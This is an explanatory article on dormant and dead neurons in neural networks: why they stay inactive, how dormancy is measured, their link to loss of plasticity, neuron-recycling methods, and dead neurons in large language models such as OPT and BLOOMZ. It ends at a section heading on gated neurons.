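# Dormant capacity in trained neural networks and what later training can do with it

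## What it means for part of a network to be unused

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit some data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of these numbers. After training, parts of the network often look idle: some elements output zero on nearly every input, engineers can delete some layers with little effect on performance, and further training leaves many of the numbers almost unchanged. These parts may be a reserve that later training could put to new use. Whether they are matters to anyone who has to judge what a released model can do, because a model with a large reserve might gain abilities that nobody tested for at release.

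### Neurons, layers and training

The basic element is the neuron, or unit. It multiplies each of its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$ by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$, the activation function. Lederer (2021), in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, gives the definition, here with simpler letters:

$$a = f(z), \qquad z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

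The sum $z$ is the pre-activation and the result $a$ is the neuron's activation. A neuron "fires" on an input when its activation is clearly above zero. A layer is a set of neurons that read the same inputs, and a network feeds the activations of one layer into the next. Training changes the weights and biases, but usually not the activation function, which the designers choose.

That function must be nonlinear, because a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. The simplest popular choice is ReLU, $f(z) = \max(0, z)$, which has slope 1 for positive $z$ and slope 0 for negative $z$. Many language models use GeLU instead, $f(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. GeLU has a similar shape to ReLU, but on the negative side it dips to about −0.17 and then gradually returns towards zero as $z$ decreases.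 Its slope is small but nonzero at $z = -1$ (about −0.08) and $z = -3$ (about −0.012).

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. A loss function $L$ measures how wrong the outputs are, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Each training step adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ is the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy.

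Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer here is a pair of blocks rather than a single row of neurons. For each token, the attention block computes how much weight to give to other tokens and mixes in information from them accordingly. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately, using a small network of the form $W_2\, f(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. The middle part of this network usually has several times as many neurons as the token's list has numbers, and these are what people normally mean by the neurons of a language model. Each block adds its output to the list it received, so the list still gets through if the block is deleted.

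Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, on examples of the desired output (supervised) or on rewards (reinforcement learning). It can change every weight, or it can freeze them all and train a small addition called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The weight difference is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the starting model's. Fine-tuning may teach a skill the model lacked, or it may only bring out a skill the model already had, which is called elicitation.

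### Why a dead ReLU neuron stays dead

A neuron is dead on a given set of inputs if its activation is zero for all of them. For example, a ReLU neuron is dead on the training data if its pre-activation is negative for every training input. This happens if the neuron's weights and bias are negative and the values it receives are never negative, such as when they come from another ReLU layer.

Write $w_j$ for the neuron's incoming weights, $v_k$ for its outgoing weight to neuron $k$ of the next layer, and $\delta_k$ for the rate at which the loss changes with neuron $k$'s pre-activation. For one input, the chain rule gives

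$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = \delta_k\, a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \Big(\sum_k \delta_k v_k\Big) f'(z)\, x_j$$

The gradient for the outgoing weights contains the factor $a$, which is zero because the neuron outputs nothing. The gradients for the incoming weights and the bias contain the factor $f'(z)$, which is zero because ReLU is flat below zero. Both factors are zero for every input, so the summed gradients are also zero, however large the network's error is. The step therefore leaves the neuron's weights and bias unchanged, and the next step starts from the same values.

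An inactive neuron can become active again if its inputs $x_j$ change. For a neuron deep in the network, these inputs are activations of earlier neurons, which training may still be changing, and a large enough change can push the sum above zero on some input. A neuron in the first layer takes the data directly, so it can recover only on different data. Lederer works through a toy network in which a ReLU neuron gets no gradient on a negative input and gets one again as soon as a positive input arrives, and concludes that neurons rarely stay dead for a whole training run. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, are less optimistic. They describe how training noise may push an active neuron into the inactive region, where it stops moving and becomes active again only if the region's boundary shifts. In their image networks, few inactive neurons recovered. The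 two accounts disagree less than they seem to, since Lederer's neuron was inactive on a single input and theirs were inactive, to within a small tolerance, across the training data.

The argument covers only the gradient of the task loss, and some training methods also change the weights in other ways. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) adds a penalty that pushes the weight vectors of a layer towards right angles with one another. As the live neurons' weights change, the penalty changes the dead neurons' weights too, and some of them become active again. The argument also depends on ReLU having zero slope for negative inputs. An inactive GeLU neuron normally keeps some gradient, although at $z = -6$ the slope is only about −0.00000004, so the neuron is practically stuck.

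### Measuring how quiet a neuron is

Exact zeros are a strict test, and researchers often want to count neurons that are merely very quiet. The standard measure comes from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who devised it for game-playing agents. A neuron's dormancy score is its mean absolute activation over a set of inputs, divided by the average of that quantity across the layer:

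$$s_i = \frac{\text{mean of } |a_i|}{\text{layer average of the means}}$$

A neuron is dormant at threshold $\tau$ if $s_i \le \tau$. In a layer of four neurons with mean activations 2.0, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02, the layer mean is 1.0, so the scores equal the activations. Only the last neuron is dormant at a threshold of 0.025, and the same is true at 0.1, the looser threshold that Sokar and colleagues used for most of their performance tests. At a threshold of 0, none of the four is dormant, because even the last one is slightly active.

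The score can mislead because it is relative to the layer mean. If the first neuron's mean activation rose from 2.0 to 200, the layer mean would be about 50 and the third neuron's score would drop to about 0.01, so it would count as dormant even though its own behaviour had not changed. The score also averages over inputs, so a mean of 0.02 could come from a neuron that always outputs 0.02, or from one that outputs 20 on one input in a thousand and zero otherwise.

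A low score also does not mean that a neuron has stopped learning. The formula for the incoming gradient does not contain $a$, and a ReLU neuron has slope 1 whenever its activation is positive, so a neuron with a faint activation can still learn at full speed. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Measure gradients, not activations!* that, in a network controlling a simulated dog, a procedure for resetting low-activation neurons reset many that had large gradients. They propose computing the same score from gradient sizes instead of activations. They prove that in plain ReLU networks, a neuron with an activation score of exactly 0 also has a gradient score of 0. The two scores can diverge when the activation score is above 0.

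### Four meanings of "unused"

People call part of a network unused on at least four different grounds:

- A neuron does not fire on some set of inputs.
- Someone can remove a part (a weight, a neuron, a whole layer) with little loss of performance. Doing so is pruning.
- Later training leaves a weight unchanged, or nearly so.
- The model does not show a skill that its weights already support. Such a skill is a latent capability, and one way to test for it is to see how little prompting or training brings it out.

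Pruning has the longest history. In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla deleted the weights whose removal they estimated would raise the loss least. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork (a "winning ticket") that, trained alone from its original starting weights, matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. The hypothesis is about which weights are enough for the original task and leaves open whether the rest could learn another.

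None of the four implies another. A neuron that is dead on a test set can be deleted without affecting the network's output on that set, but a neuron that is inactive on English prose might be essential for Korean. A neuron can also be removable while it is active. If two identical neurons fire constantly, deleting one and doubling the other's outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably have changed both neurons, so being removable does not protect a weight from change.

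Weights that stay unchanged during fine-tuning may still be in use. LoRA freezes all the original weights, but the model still uses them. Even when all weights can change, some barely do because they already do what the new task needs, so their gradients are small. Conversely, a neuron that was silent in testing may activate on the fine-tuning data, and its weights may then change a lot.

Hidden skills are a different case because they don't require idle parts. If people question a model only in English, its ability in French stays hidden, but many of the neurons it would need for French may be active for other purposes. A neuron that is dead on every possible input contributes to no skill, and its weights are whatever they were when it died.

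None of these four observations alone establishes whether a network has spare capacity, meaning parts that could take on a new function without harming what the network already does. Spare capacity is also separate from plasticity, which is how well a network learns new data within a fixed training budget. Rosseau and colleagues define plasticity as the share of avoidable loss that training removes within the budget. If a network starts 0.8 above the lowest loss it could reach and ends 0.2 above it, its plasticity is 0.75. Loss of plasticity is a fall in this ability as training goes on, and it is different from catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of old skills when a network learns something new. Dead neurons show that a part of a network can be idle without being trainable. They are free for any new purpose, but ordinary training can't change them because they receive no gradient.

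### Superposition, or why a quiet neuron may still matter

Counting idle neurons may not accurately measure a network's unused capacity, because a neuron often has more than one function. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons (or, more generally, dimensions), with each feature as a pattern across several of them. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

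*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes very small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

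In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature of strength 1 also produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the two features further away. A ReLU on the output removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can remove the positive ones. The readings become unreliable only when several features are active together, which is rare if each feature is rarely active. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, though they also observed that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in large language models.

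Sharing neurons can reduce accuracy. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a network with eight hidden neurons to evaluate logical formulas made of eight clauses, each true only when four particular conditions all hold. The network reached 78.7% accuracy. When they spread the same number of non-zero weights over sixteen neurons, accuracy rose to 99.4% if they split the weights by clause and to 88.7% if they split them at random.

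The neurons that detect clauses in these networks also show that a neuron can be useful while being inactive most of the time. Such a neuron has four positive weights and a negative bias, and outputs zero unless all four conditions hold. With weights of 1 and a bias of −3, it would fire on one in sixteen random true-or-false inputs. A similar neuron with ten conditions and a bias of −9 would fire on one in 1,024, with a mean activation of about 0.001. In a layer whose mean activation is 0.1, its dormancy score would be 0.01, below the 0.025 threshold. If no other neuron detects that combination, deleting this one would make the network fail on every case that depends on it, and a test set of a few hundred inputs could easily contain no such cases.

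Superposition also means that a layer in which every neuron is in use may still have room for another rare feature, though adding it would slightly increase interference with the features already there. A network with no dormant neurons could therefore still have spare capacity to learn something new.

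## Game-playing and image networks whose units fall silent

Some of the clearest evidence on dormant neurons comes from networks that play video games or classify images. Researchers can retrain these small networks many times, so they can test directly whether dormant neurons help with a new task. In the tests so far, ordinary training made little use of these neurons, but resetting them often restored some of the network's ability to learn. It is less clear that the neurons' dormancy had caused the loss of that ability.

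### Dormant neurons in Atari agents

Sokar and colleagues worked mainly with DQN, a reinforcement learning method for Atari games. A DQN network takes in recent screen images and estimates, for each available action, how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action. Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the training target for each estimate comes partly from the network itself:

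$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the next screen, and $Q(s', a')$ is the estimate that a slightly older copy of the network gives for action $a'$ there. The factor $\gamma$ (0.99 in these experiments) makes later rewards count for less. Because the targets depend on the network's own earlier estimates, they change as the network learns.

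For this analysis, a neuron counted as dormant only if its dormancy score was exactly 0, meaning it was silent on every input in the test batch. The share of such neurons rose steadily during training. The same happened in a more data-efficient Atari agent and in SAC, a method for controlling simulated robots.

Most of these neurons seem to have stayed dormant. Sokar and colleagues found that the overlap between currently and previously dormant neurons in the last hidden layer grew as training went on. They also deleted each neuron as soon as it became dormant, and the agents scored about as well as agents that kept their dormant neurons. If many dormant neurons had later become useful, deleting them should have lowered the scores somewhat.

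The number of dormant neurons also depended on how often the network was updated. DQN normally makes one gradient update for every four steps of play. With more updates per step, more neurons went dormant and scores fell. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter lessened both problems but still left many neurons dormant. Leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs instead of 0, reduced dormancy only slightly.

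To find out what was silencing the neurons, Sokar and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. With fixed labels, the share of dormant neurons fell over time. When they reshuffled the labels every 20 epochs, the share rose, with a sharp jump at each reshuffle.

A game-playing agent's inputs also change during training, because its own behaviour determines which screens it sees. Sokar and colleagues removed this change by training agents on a fixed set of recorded games, and dormant neurons still accumulated. When they also replaced the moving targets with fixed random ones, the number of dormant neurons fell. They concluded that moving targets are the main cause of dormancy and that changing inputs matter much less.

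Both experiments changed what the targets were as well as whether they moved. But the scrambled targets were the moving ones in the CIFAR-10 test and the fixed ones in the game test, so scrambling alone can't explain both results. The conclusion seems fairly safe for networks of this kind.

### Retraining a network full of dormant neurons

If dormant neurons were spare capacity, a network with many of them should learn a new task about as well as a fresh network does. To test this, Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN agent for 40 million frames with four times the usual number of updates, which leaves many neurons dormant. They also trained a second agent on the game Demon Attack with the default settings, and it played well.

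They then trained the first network to reproduce the second network's outputs. This was plain regression, with a fixed number to predict for each input and no exploration or self-generated targets. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialised network on the same inputs and targets, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

The fresh network improved throughout, and its dormancy level stayed stable. The pretrained network got worse as training went on, and even more of its neurons went dormant. So having many idle neurons did not help the network learn, at least with ordinary gradient descent, as the zero-gradient argument predicts for dead ReLU neurons.

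The result doesn't show that the dormant neurons were the obstacle, though. After 40 million frames, the live neurons' weights were also very different from those of a fresh network, and that alone might have made retraining difficult. Dormancy also kept rising even though the targets had stopped moving, so something else about the trained weights was probably driving it. A cleaner test would have reset only the dormant neurons before retraining.

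When Sokar and colleagues made the layers two or four times as wide, the percentage of dormant neurons stayed about the same, so the widest network had roughly four times as many of them. Its scores were only slightly better.

### Image classifiers and a simulated ant that stop learning

In video games, it is hard to tell whether an agent has failed to learn or failed to explore. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by starting with image classification. Their main benchmark, Continual ImageNet, is a long sequence of tasks in which the network must distinguish two classes of picture, such as cats and houses. Each task has 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the network goes through the training images 250 times before moving to the next pair of classes. The classes are paired at random, so later tasks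 are no harder than earlier ones on average, and if accuracy falls, the network must be learning less well.

At the start of each task, the researchers reset the output layer but kept all the other weights. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was near or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden neurons and only computes weighted sums of the pixels. The results are averages over 30 runs, and accuracy declined at every step size the researchers show.

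They also tested a deeper, 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures. The network started with five classes and received five more at a time, training for 200 epochs at each stage. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a loss of accuracy. Because more classes make the task harder, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network was more accurate up to about 40 classes but then fell behind, and by 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower.

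Inside this network, the number of units that fired on fewer than 1% of inputs rose rapidly. The stable rank of the last hidden layer also fell. To compute it, one records the layer's activations on many inputs as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. The matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ show how strongly the activations vary along each of a set of independent directions. Dohare and colleagues define the stable rank as the smallest number of directions that account for over 99% of the total:

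$$\min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{j}\sigma_j} > 0.99\Big\}$$

A layer of 512 neurons with a stable rank of 50 would produce little more than 50 independent patterns. Dead neurons and live neurons that duplicate one another both lower the rank, so it captures unused capacity that a count of dormant neurons misses.

In the last test, a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints had to learn to walk using PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The researchers changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps. On average over 100 runs, standard PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse.

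PPO also failed with constant friction. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, and its stable rank had dropped sharply. Forgetting explains part of this, since the agent lost its ability to walk. But it also could not learn to walk again, which is a loss of plasticity. Researchers usually stop such experiments at about 3 million steps, which may be why few had noticed the collapse.

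These are extreme training histories. Dohare and colleagues expect the loss to matter much less when a network learns only a few tasks in a row, as in ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning (plasticity in language models is a separate question). How suddenly the tasks change may also matter. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that the loss is much less of a problem when tasks change gradually. Gradual change does not always prevent it, though, since Dohare and colleagues also found a loss in a small regression problem where the input distribution shifted by one bit at a time.

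### Two algorithms for recycling neurons

Both groups proposed to reset neurons that contribute little. The method of Sokar and colleagues is called ReDo, for "recycling dormant neurons". In their main Atari experiments it works as follows:

1. Every 1,000 training steps, compute each neuron's dormancy score on a batch of 64 inputs.
2. If the score is at or below the threshold (usually 0.1), draw new incoming weights from the random distribution used at the start of training.
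3. Set that neuron's outgoing weights to zero, and continue training.

Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, replaces neurons at a slow, steady rate instead. It gives each neuron a utility $u$, a running average that depends on both its activation $a$ and its outgoing weights $v_k$:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|a| \sum_k |v_k|$$

The algorithm then has these steps:

1. After each gradient update, update every neuron's utility and add one to its age.
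2. In each layer, multiply the number of neurons older than a set age by a small replacement rate, and add the result to a running count.
3. When the count passes 1, take the neuron with the lowest utility among those old enough, and give it random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. Set its age and utility to zero, and subtract 1 from the count.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the replacement rate was 0.00001 and the last hidden layer had 512 neurons, so the algorithm replaced about one neuron in that layer every 200 updates, whether or not any were dormant. ReDo instead resets all the neurons below its threshold at once, and does nothing if there are none. The algorithm needs a minimum age for replacement because a new neuron has zero outgoing weights and therefore zero utility, so the algorithm would otherwise replace it again immediately. ReDo doesn't need a minimum age because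 its score ignores outgoing weights.

Both methods use random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, and the gradient formulas from the previous section explain why. The neuron affects the next layer only through the products $v_k a$, which are zero whatever $a$ is when every $v_k$ is zero, so adding the new neuron does not change the network's output. Discarding the old neuron also leaves the output unchanged if that neuron was dead, but changes it slightly if it was only quiet.

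The neuron can still learn, because the gradient for an outgoing weight is $\delta_k a$, which does not depend on the weight's current value. With random incoming weights, $a$ is normally positive on some inputs, so the outgoing weights start to change at the first update. The incoming weights do not change at that update, because their gradient contains the factor $\sum_k \delta_k v_k$, which is still zero.

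Suppose $a = 0.5$ and $\delta_k = -0.2$ on one input, and the step size is 0.1. The first update raises $v_k$ from 0 to 0.01. If $\delta_k$ is still about −0.2 at the second update, $v_k\delta_k$ is about −0.002 instead of zero, so the incoming weights start to move too.

The alternatives are worse. A ReLU neuron with zero incoming weights and a zero bias outputs zero and gets no gradient, so it would remain dead. Random outgoing weights would let the neuron learn but would also add noise to the network's output. Sokar and colleagues tried this on five games and got lower scores.

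Across 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the drop in DQN's scores that comes with more updates per step, and it did better than weight decay or periodically resetting a whole layer. Performance collapsed when the same number of randomly chosen neurons, or the most active ones, were recycled instead of dormant ones.

Continual backpropagation maintained its accuracy over 5,000 tasks of Continual ImageNet and removed the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100. On the 5,000th ImageNet task, it reached its best accuracy after about ten epochs, while a newly initialized network needed about 125, so the recycled network had kept something useful from earlier tasks. Little-used neurons can therefore serve as spare capacity for later training, but only if they are reset.

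### L2 regularisation and Shrink and Perturb

Other repairs act on every weight and don't look for idle neurons at all. L2 regularisation adds a penalty of $\lambda \sum w^2$ to the loss, so that each update also pulls the weights towards zero:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - 2\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Shrink and Perturb, which Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams published in 2020, also shrinks the weights, but then adds a small random number to each one.

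Shrink and Perturb affects a dead neuron very differently from L2 regularisation. The loss gives the neuron no gradient, so L2 just multiplies its weights by a number slightly below 1 at each step. If the bias shrinks too, the pre-activation becomes less negative but never changes sign, and the neuron stays dead unless its inputs change. Shrink and Perturb also adds noise, so random weights gradually replace the old ones, which amounts to a slow reinitialisation. Eventually the noise can push the pre-activation above zero on some input.

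Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of 800 handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a new way. With ordinary training, the networks lost plasticity and up to 25% of their units died. L2 regularization reduced the loss of plasticity, but the share of dead units kept rising. Shrink and Perturb reduced the number of dead units and almost eliminated the loss of plasticity, but it worked only within a narrow range of noise levels.

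In the other experiments, neither L2 alone nor L2 with added noise was consistently better. Both kept their plasticity on Continual ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 network lost plasticity even though it already used L2, but it lost less when noise was added. For the ant, adding noise gave no marked improvement over L2 alone. Preventing a collapse required such strong L2 that the agent got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. Combining a weaker L2 penalty with continual backpropagation worked better.

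Prakash, He and colleagues (2025) got a somewhat different ranking on the same benchmarks in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. In their runs, L2 failed on Continual ImageNet and continual backpropagation failed on CIFAR-100. Implementation details may partly explain this. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) report in *Load Balancing Neurons* that L2 performed strongly on Continual ImageNet only when they left the biases out of the penalty. Leaving them out would revive some dead neurons, because if the bias is positive and only the weights shrink, the pre-activation eventually becomes positive again.

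### Whether dormancy causes the loss

The evidence best fits dormancy being one of several causes. Resetting low-scoring neurons helped the Atari agents while resetting random ones harmed them, which supports a role for dormancy. Liu and colleagues also varied how many low-gradient neurons they reset in a network controlling a simulated dog, and performance was worse the more of these neurons they left in place. But resetting also introduces fresh random weights, and in Sokar and colleagues' agents it slightly raised the rank of the last hidden layer, so the benefit might not come from ending the dormancy itself.

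The number of dormant units also does not always predict how much plasticity a network loses. In the scrambled-digit tasks, L2 preserved plasticity better than ordinary training even though units kept dying. With dropout, which switches off random units during training, the share of dead units was about the same as in ordinary training, but the loss of plasticity was worse. SAC agents also accumulate dormant neurons, but ReDo brought them no gain at the normal network size. Sokar and colleagues suspect that these networks had more neurons than they needed.

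Robine and colleagues reran Continual ImageNet and class-incremental CIFAR-100 with many of the proposed repairs. The accuracies below are averages over the last 100 of 2,000 tasks for ImageNet and over the last few stages for CIFAR-100. The dormancy figures use a threshold of 0.01.

| Method | Continual ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Dormant units at the end (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|
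| No added repair | 79.0% | 74.4% | 50.0% |
| ReDo | 81.7% | 72.7% | 62.3% |
| Shrink and Perturb | 88.3% | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| Continual backpropagation | 88.8% | 76.7% | under 5% |
| L2 towards the initial weights | 87.2% | 76.9% | under 5% |
| Load balancing | 89.8% | 78.0% | under 5% |

On CIFAR-100, the methods with more dormant units had lower accuracy, and those with under 5% dormant units matched or beat a network trained from scratch, which reached 76.6%. This supports a link between dormancy and the loss. The ImageNet results support it less. ReDo removed most of the nearly silent neurons there, yet accuracy rose by less than three points. Many of the remaining neurons fired on 75 to 95% of inputs. A ReLU neuron that is nearly always on behaves almost like a linear one, so it adds little to what the network can represent, and the dormancy score doesn't detect this.

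Load balancing, the method that Robine and colleagues propose, adds an offset to each neuron's pre-activation, raising the offset slightly if the neuron fires too rarely and lowering it if the neuron fires too often. With a target of 50%, it gave the best accuracy in the table, though on ImageNet about ten points of its eleven-point gain over the unrepaired network came from adding batch normalisation (which rescales pre-activations) and L2. Accuracy doesn't depend only on firing rates. Another form of normalisation reached 91.2% on ImageNet with rates spread widely between 0 and 100%, and forcing them all to 50% lowered accuracy to 90.7%.

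Surprisingly, ReDo ended with more dormant units on CIFAR-100 than no repair. Liu and colleagues had found that ReDo improved accuracy on a similar CIFAR-100 task, but with a plain fully connected network. They argue that activation scores become unreliable when a network adds signals from several branches before the activation function, as residual networks do, or rescales signals through normalisation. In their simulated-dog network, which does both, resetting by gradient size worked much better than ReDo, and deleting the neurons with small gradients reduced performance only slightly.

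That may explain part of the CIFAR-100 result, but continual backpropagation also relies on activations and did well on the same residual network. The pace of replacement may matter more. Continual backpropagation replaces neurons slowly, one at a time, while ReDo checked for dormant neurons every 100 steps and could reset many at once.

Gradient measurements also provide evidence that neurons can get stuck. Liu and colleagues tracked 1,000 neurons that had very small gradients early in training, and none of those gradients rose back above the threshold. This fits what Sokar and colleagues found with activations.

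Other explanations look at the whole network. Prakash and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a loss of curvature in the loss function. In a simplified model of training, the network's error splits into independent components, and each gradient step multiplies a component by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the component's curvature. After 1,000 steps with $\eta = 0.01$, a component with $\lambda = 1$ has nearly disappeared, while one with $\lambda = 0.01$ keeps about 90% of its size. If most curvatures are close to zero when a new task starts, the network can't learn the task within its training budget unless the remaining error lies in the few curved directions.

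On Continual ImageNet, Prakash and colleagues found a wide range of curvatures at the start of task 100, but by task 1,400 most were near zero. Networks with more curvature at the start of a task tended to reach higher accuracy on it. Dormancy can be part of this loss of curvature, because small changes to a dead neuron's weights don't affect the loss, so all of those directions are flat. Live neurons can contribute flat directions too. Prakash and colleagues regard inactive neurons and shrinking rank as aspects of the same collapse. *FIRE* (2026) gives some theoretical support for a common cause by proving that bringing each weight matrix closer to one that preserves lengths leads to a smoother loss surface, fewer dormant neurons and a higher rank at the same time.

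Weight growth is another possible cause of plasticity loss, but the evidence is mixed. Dohare and colleagues found that weights grew as plasticity declined. *SingularClip* (2026) describes one way this could slow learning. In layers followed by normalisation, doubling all the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. A gradient step is then half as large on weights that are twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter as large. However, Robine and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, the networks with the most dormant units had the smallest weights. They explain that dead neurons get no gradient, so only the L2 penalty acts on their weights, shrinking them.

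There is also a limit to what can be learned from any measure that ignores the new task. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that a network's activations can have high rank while gradient descent makes no progress. This happens, for example, in a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, where each of the first 98 neurons responds to only the matching input, the last two neurons respond to nothing, and all outgoing weights are zero, if the new task requires a non-zero output only on the last two inputs.

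The rank is 98 out of a possible 100, but no neuron is active on the inputs the network gets wrong, so the outgoing weights get no gradient. The incoming weights get none either, because the outgoing weights are zero. A dormancy count would also look healthy, since only two neurons are silent. The construction is artificial, and real networks are unlikely to reach exactly this state, but it shows that a network can be unable to improve on one task even when both measures suggest it can still learn.

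Wang and colleagues propose measuring the strength and consistency of the gradient on the new task. In their tests on two small benchmarks, this was a better predictor than earlier measures of how much a network would learn. It requires examples of the task, so researchers can't use it to predict how well a network would learn something that nobody has thought to test.

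## The neurons of a language model that never fired

Large language models cost too much to retrain hundreds of times, so most of the evidence on their idle neurons comes from running finished models on text and recording which neurons fire. In one such count, on models from 2022, most neurons in some layers never fired. Dead neurons seem to be much rarer in current models, which use a different kind of neuron. For any given word, many neurons in these models contribute little, but they are usually needed for other words.

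### Dead neurons in the OPT models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied OPT, a family of models that Meta released in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron either fires or outputs exactly zero. The researchers ran the models on over 20 million tokens of varied text, including Wikipedia, Reddit posts, computer code, legal documents and medical abstracts, and counted the neurons that never fired.

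In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead by this test, or at least 25,000 of the about 37,000 neurons in each of those layers. All the layers with many dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models generally had a higher share of dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often.

Voita and colleagues suggest that this happens because the early layers mostly represent shallow features, such as particular words and short phrases. There are few enough of these that a wide layer can have neurons dedicated to single features. Later layers represent meanings, which are far too numerous for that, so many meanings have to share each neuron.

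They found many such dedicated neurons. They called a neuron a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time on a group of at most five tokens, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firings. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, including one for "weather" in several spellings. Together, these detectors covered over 10,000 tokens, and those in each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers had not.

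This accounts better for neurons that fire rarely than for those that never fire. A layer could have more neurons than there are words to assign to them, but the architecture matters too. The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons and, unlike the others, normalises its activations after each block instead of before.

### Dead or only rarely active?

As Voita and colleagues point out, a silent neuron might be unable to fire, or it might respond to something so rare that their sample didn't contain it. Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the tokens are independent draws from the same source. The chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

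$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If a neuron fires on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3. A neuron that was silent over 20 million tokens could therefore still have a firing rate of up to 3 in 20 million, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would fire 150 times a day in a service that processed a billion tokens a day. It would have fired about 27,000 times over the 180 billion tokens of OPT's training, so training could have given it a function.

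That limit is for a single neuron, but even across a whole layer, chance can't explain why many neurons with much higher firing rates would stay silent. A neuron that fires on average 10 times per 20 million tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of staying silent in a sample that size. If all 37,000 neurons in a layer had that rate, only one or two would have looked dead.

The independence assumption is more doubtful, because rare words tend to cluster in a few documents. If we instead treat passages of 2,048 tokens as the independent units, the sample contained about 10,000 of them, and up to 3 in 10,000 passages could make the neuron fire. At a billion tokens a day, that is still up to about 150 passages a day, but the neuron might fire dozens of times in each. If users write in a language or file format missing from the sample, the calculation gives no limit.

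Inactivity on a small sample is weak evidence that a neuron never fires. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave the multilingual model BLOOMZ-7B 348 items of the form "The capital of X is", each in ten languages. For each item, they listed the neurons whose activation at the last token was zero or negative in all ten languages. Fewer than 10% of these neurons stayed inactive across all the items, even though the items were nearly identical. When the researchers checked every token instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% stayed inactive throughout.

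This suggests that BLOOMZ has few neurons like OPT's dead ones. It doesn't contradict the OPT result, since OPT's dead neurons stayed inactive over a far larger sample. The two tests of inactivity are comparable because BLOOMZ uses GeLU, whose output is negative wherever ReLU's would be zero.

Inactive neurons in BLOOMZ also affect its accuracy. They have small negative outputs, which can add up. When Wang and colleagues set the inactive neurons to zero, 77% of all neurons, accuracy on the English part of a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 53.8% to 36.6%. Zeroing a random 75% of neurons lowered accuracy about as much, to 36.0%.

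### Gated neurons in current models

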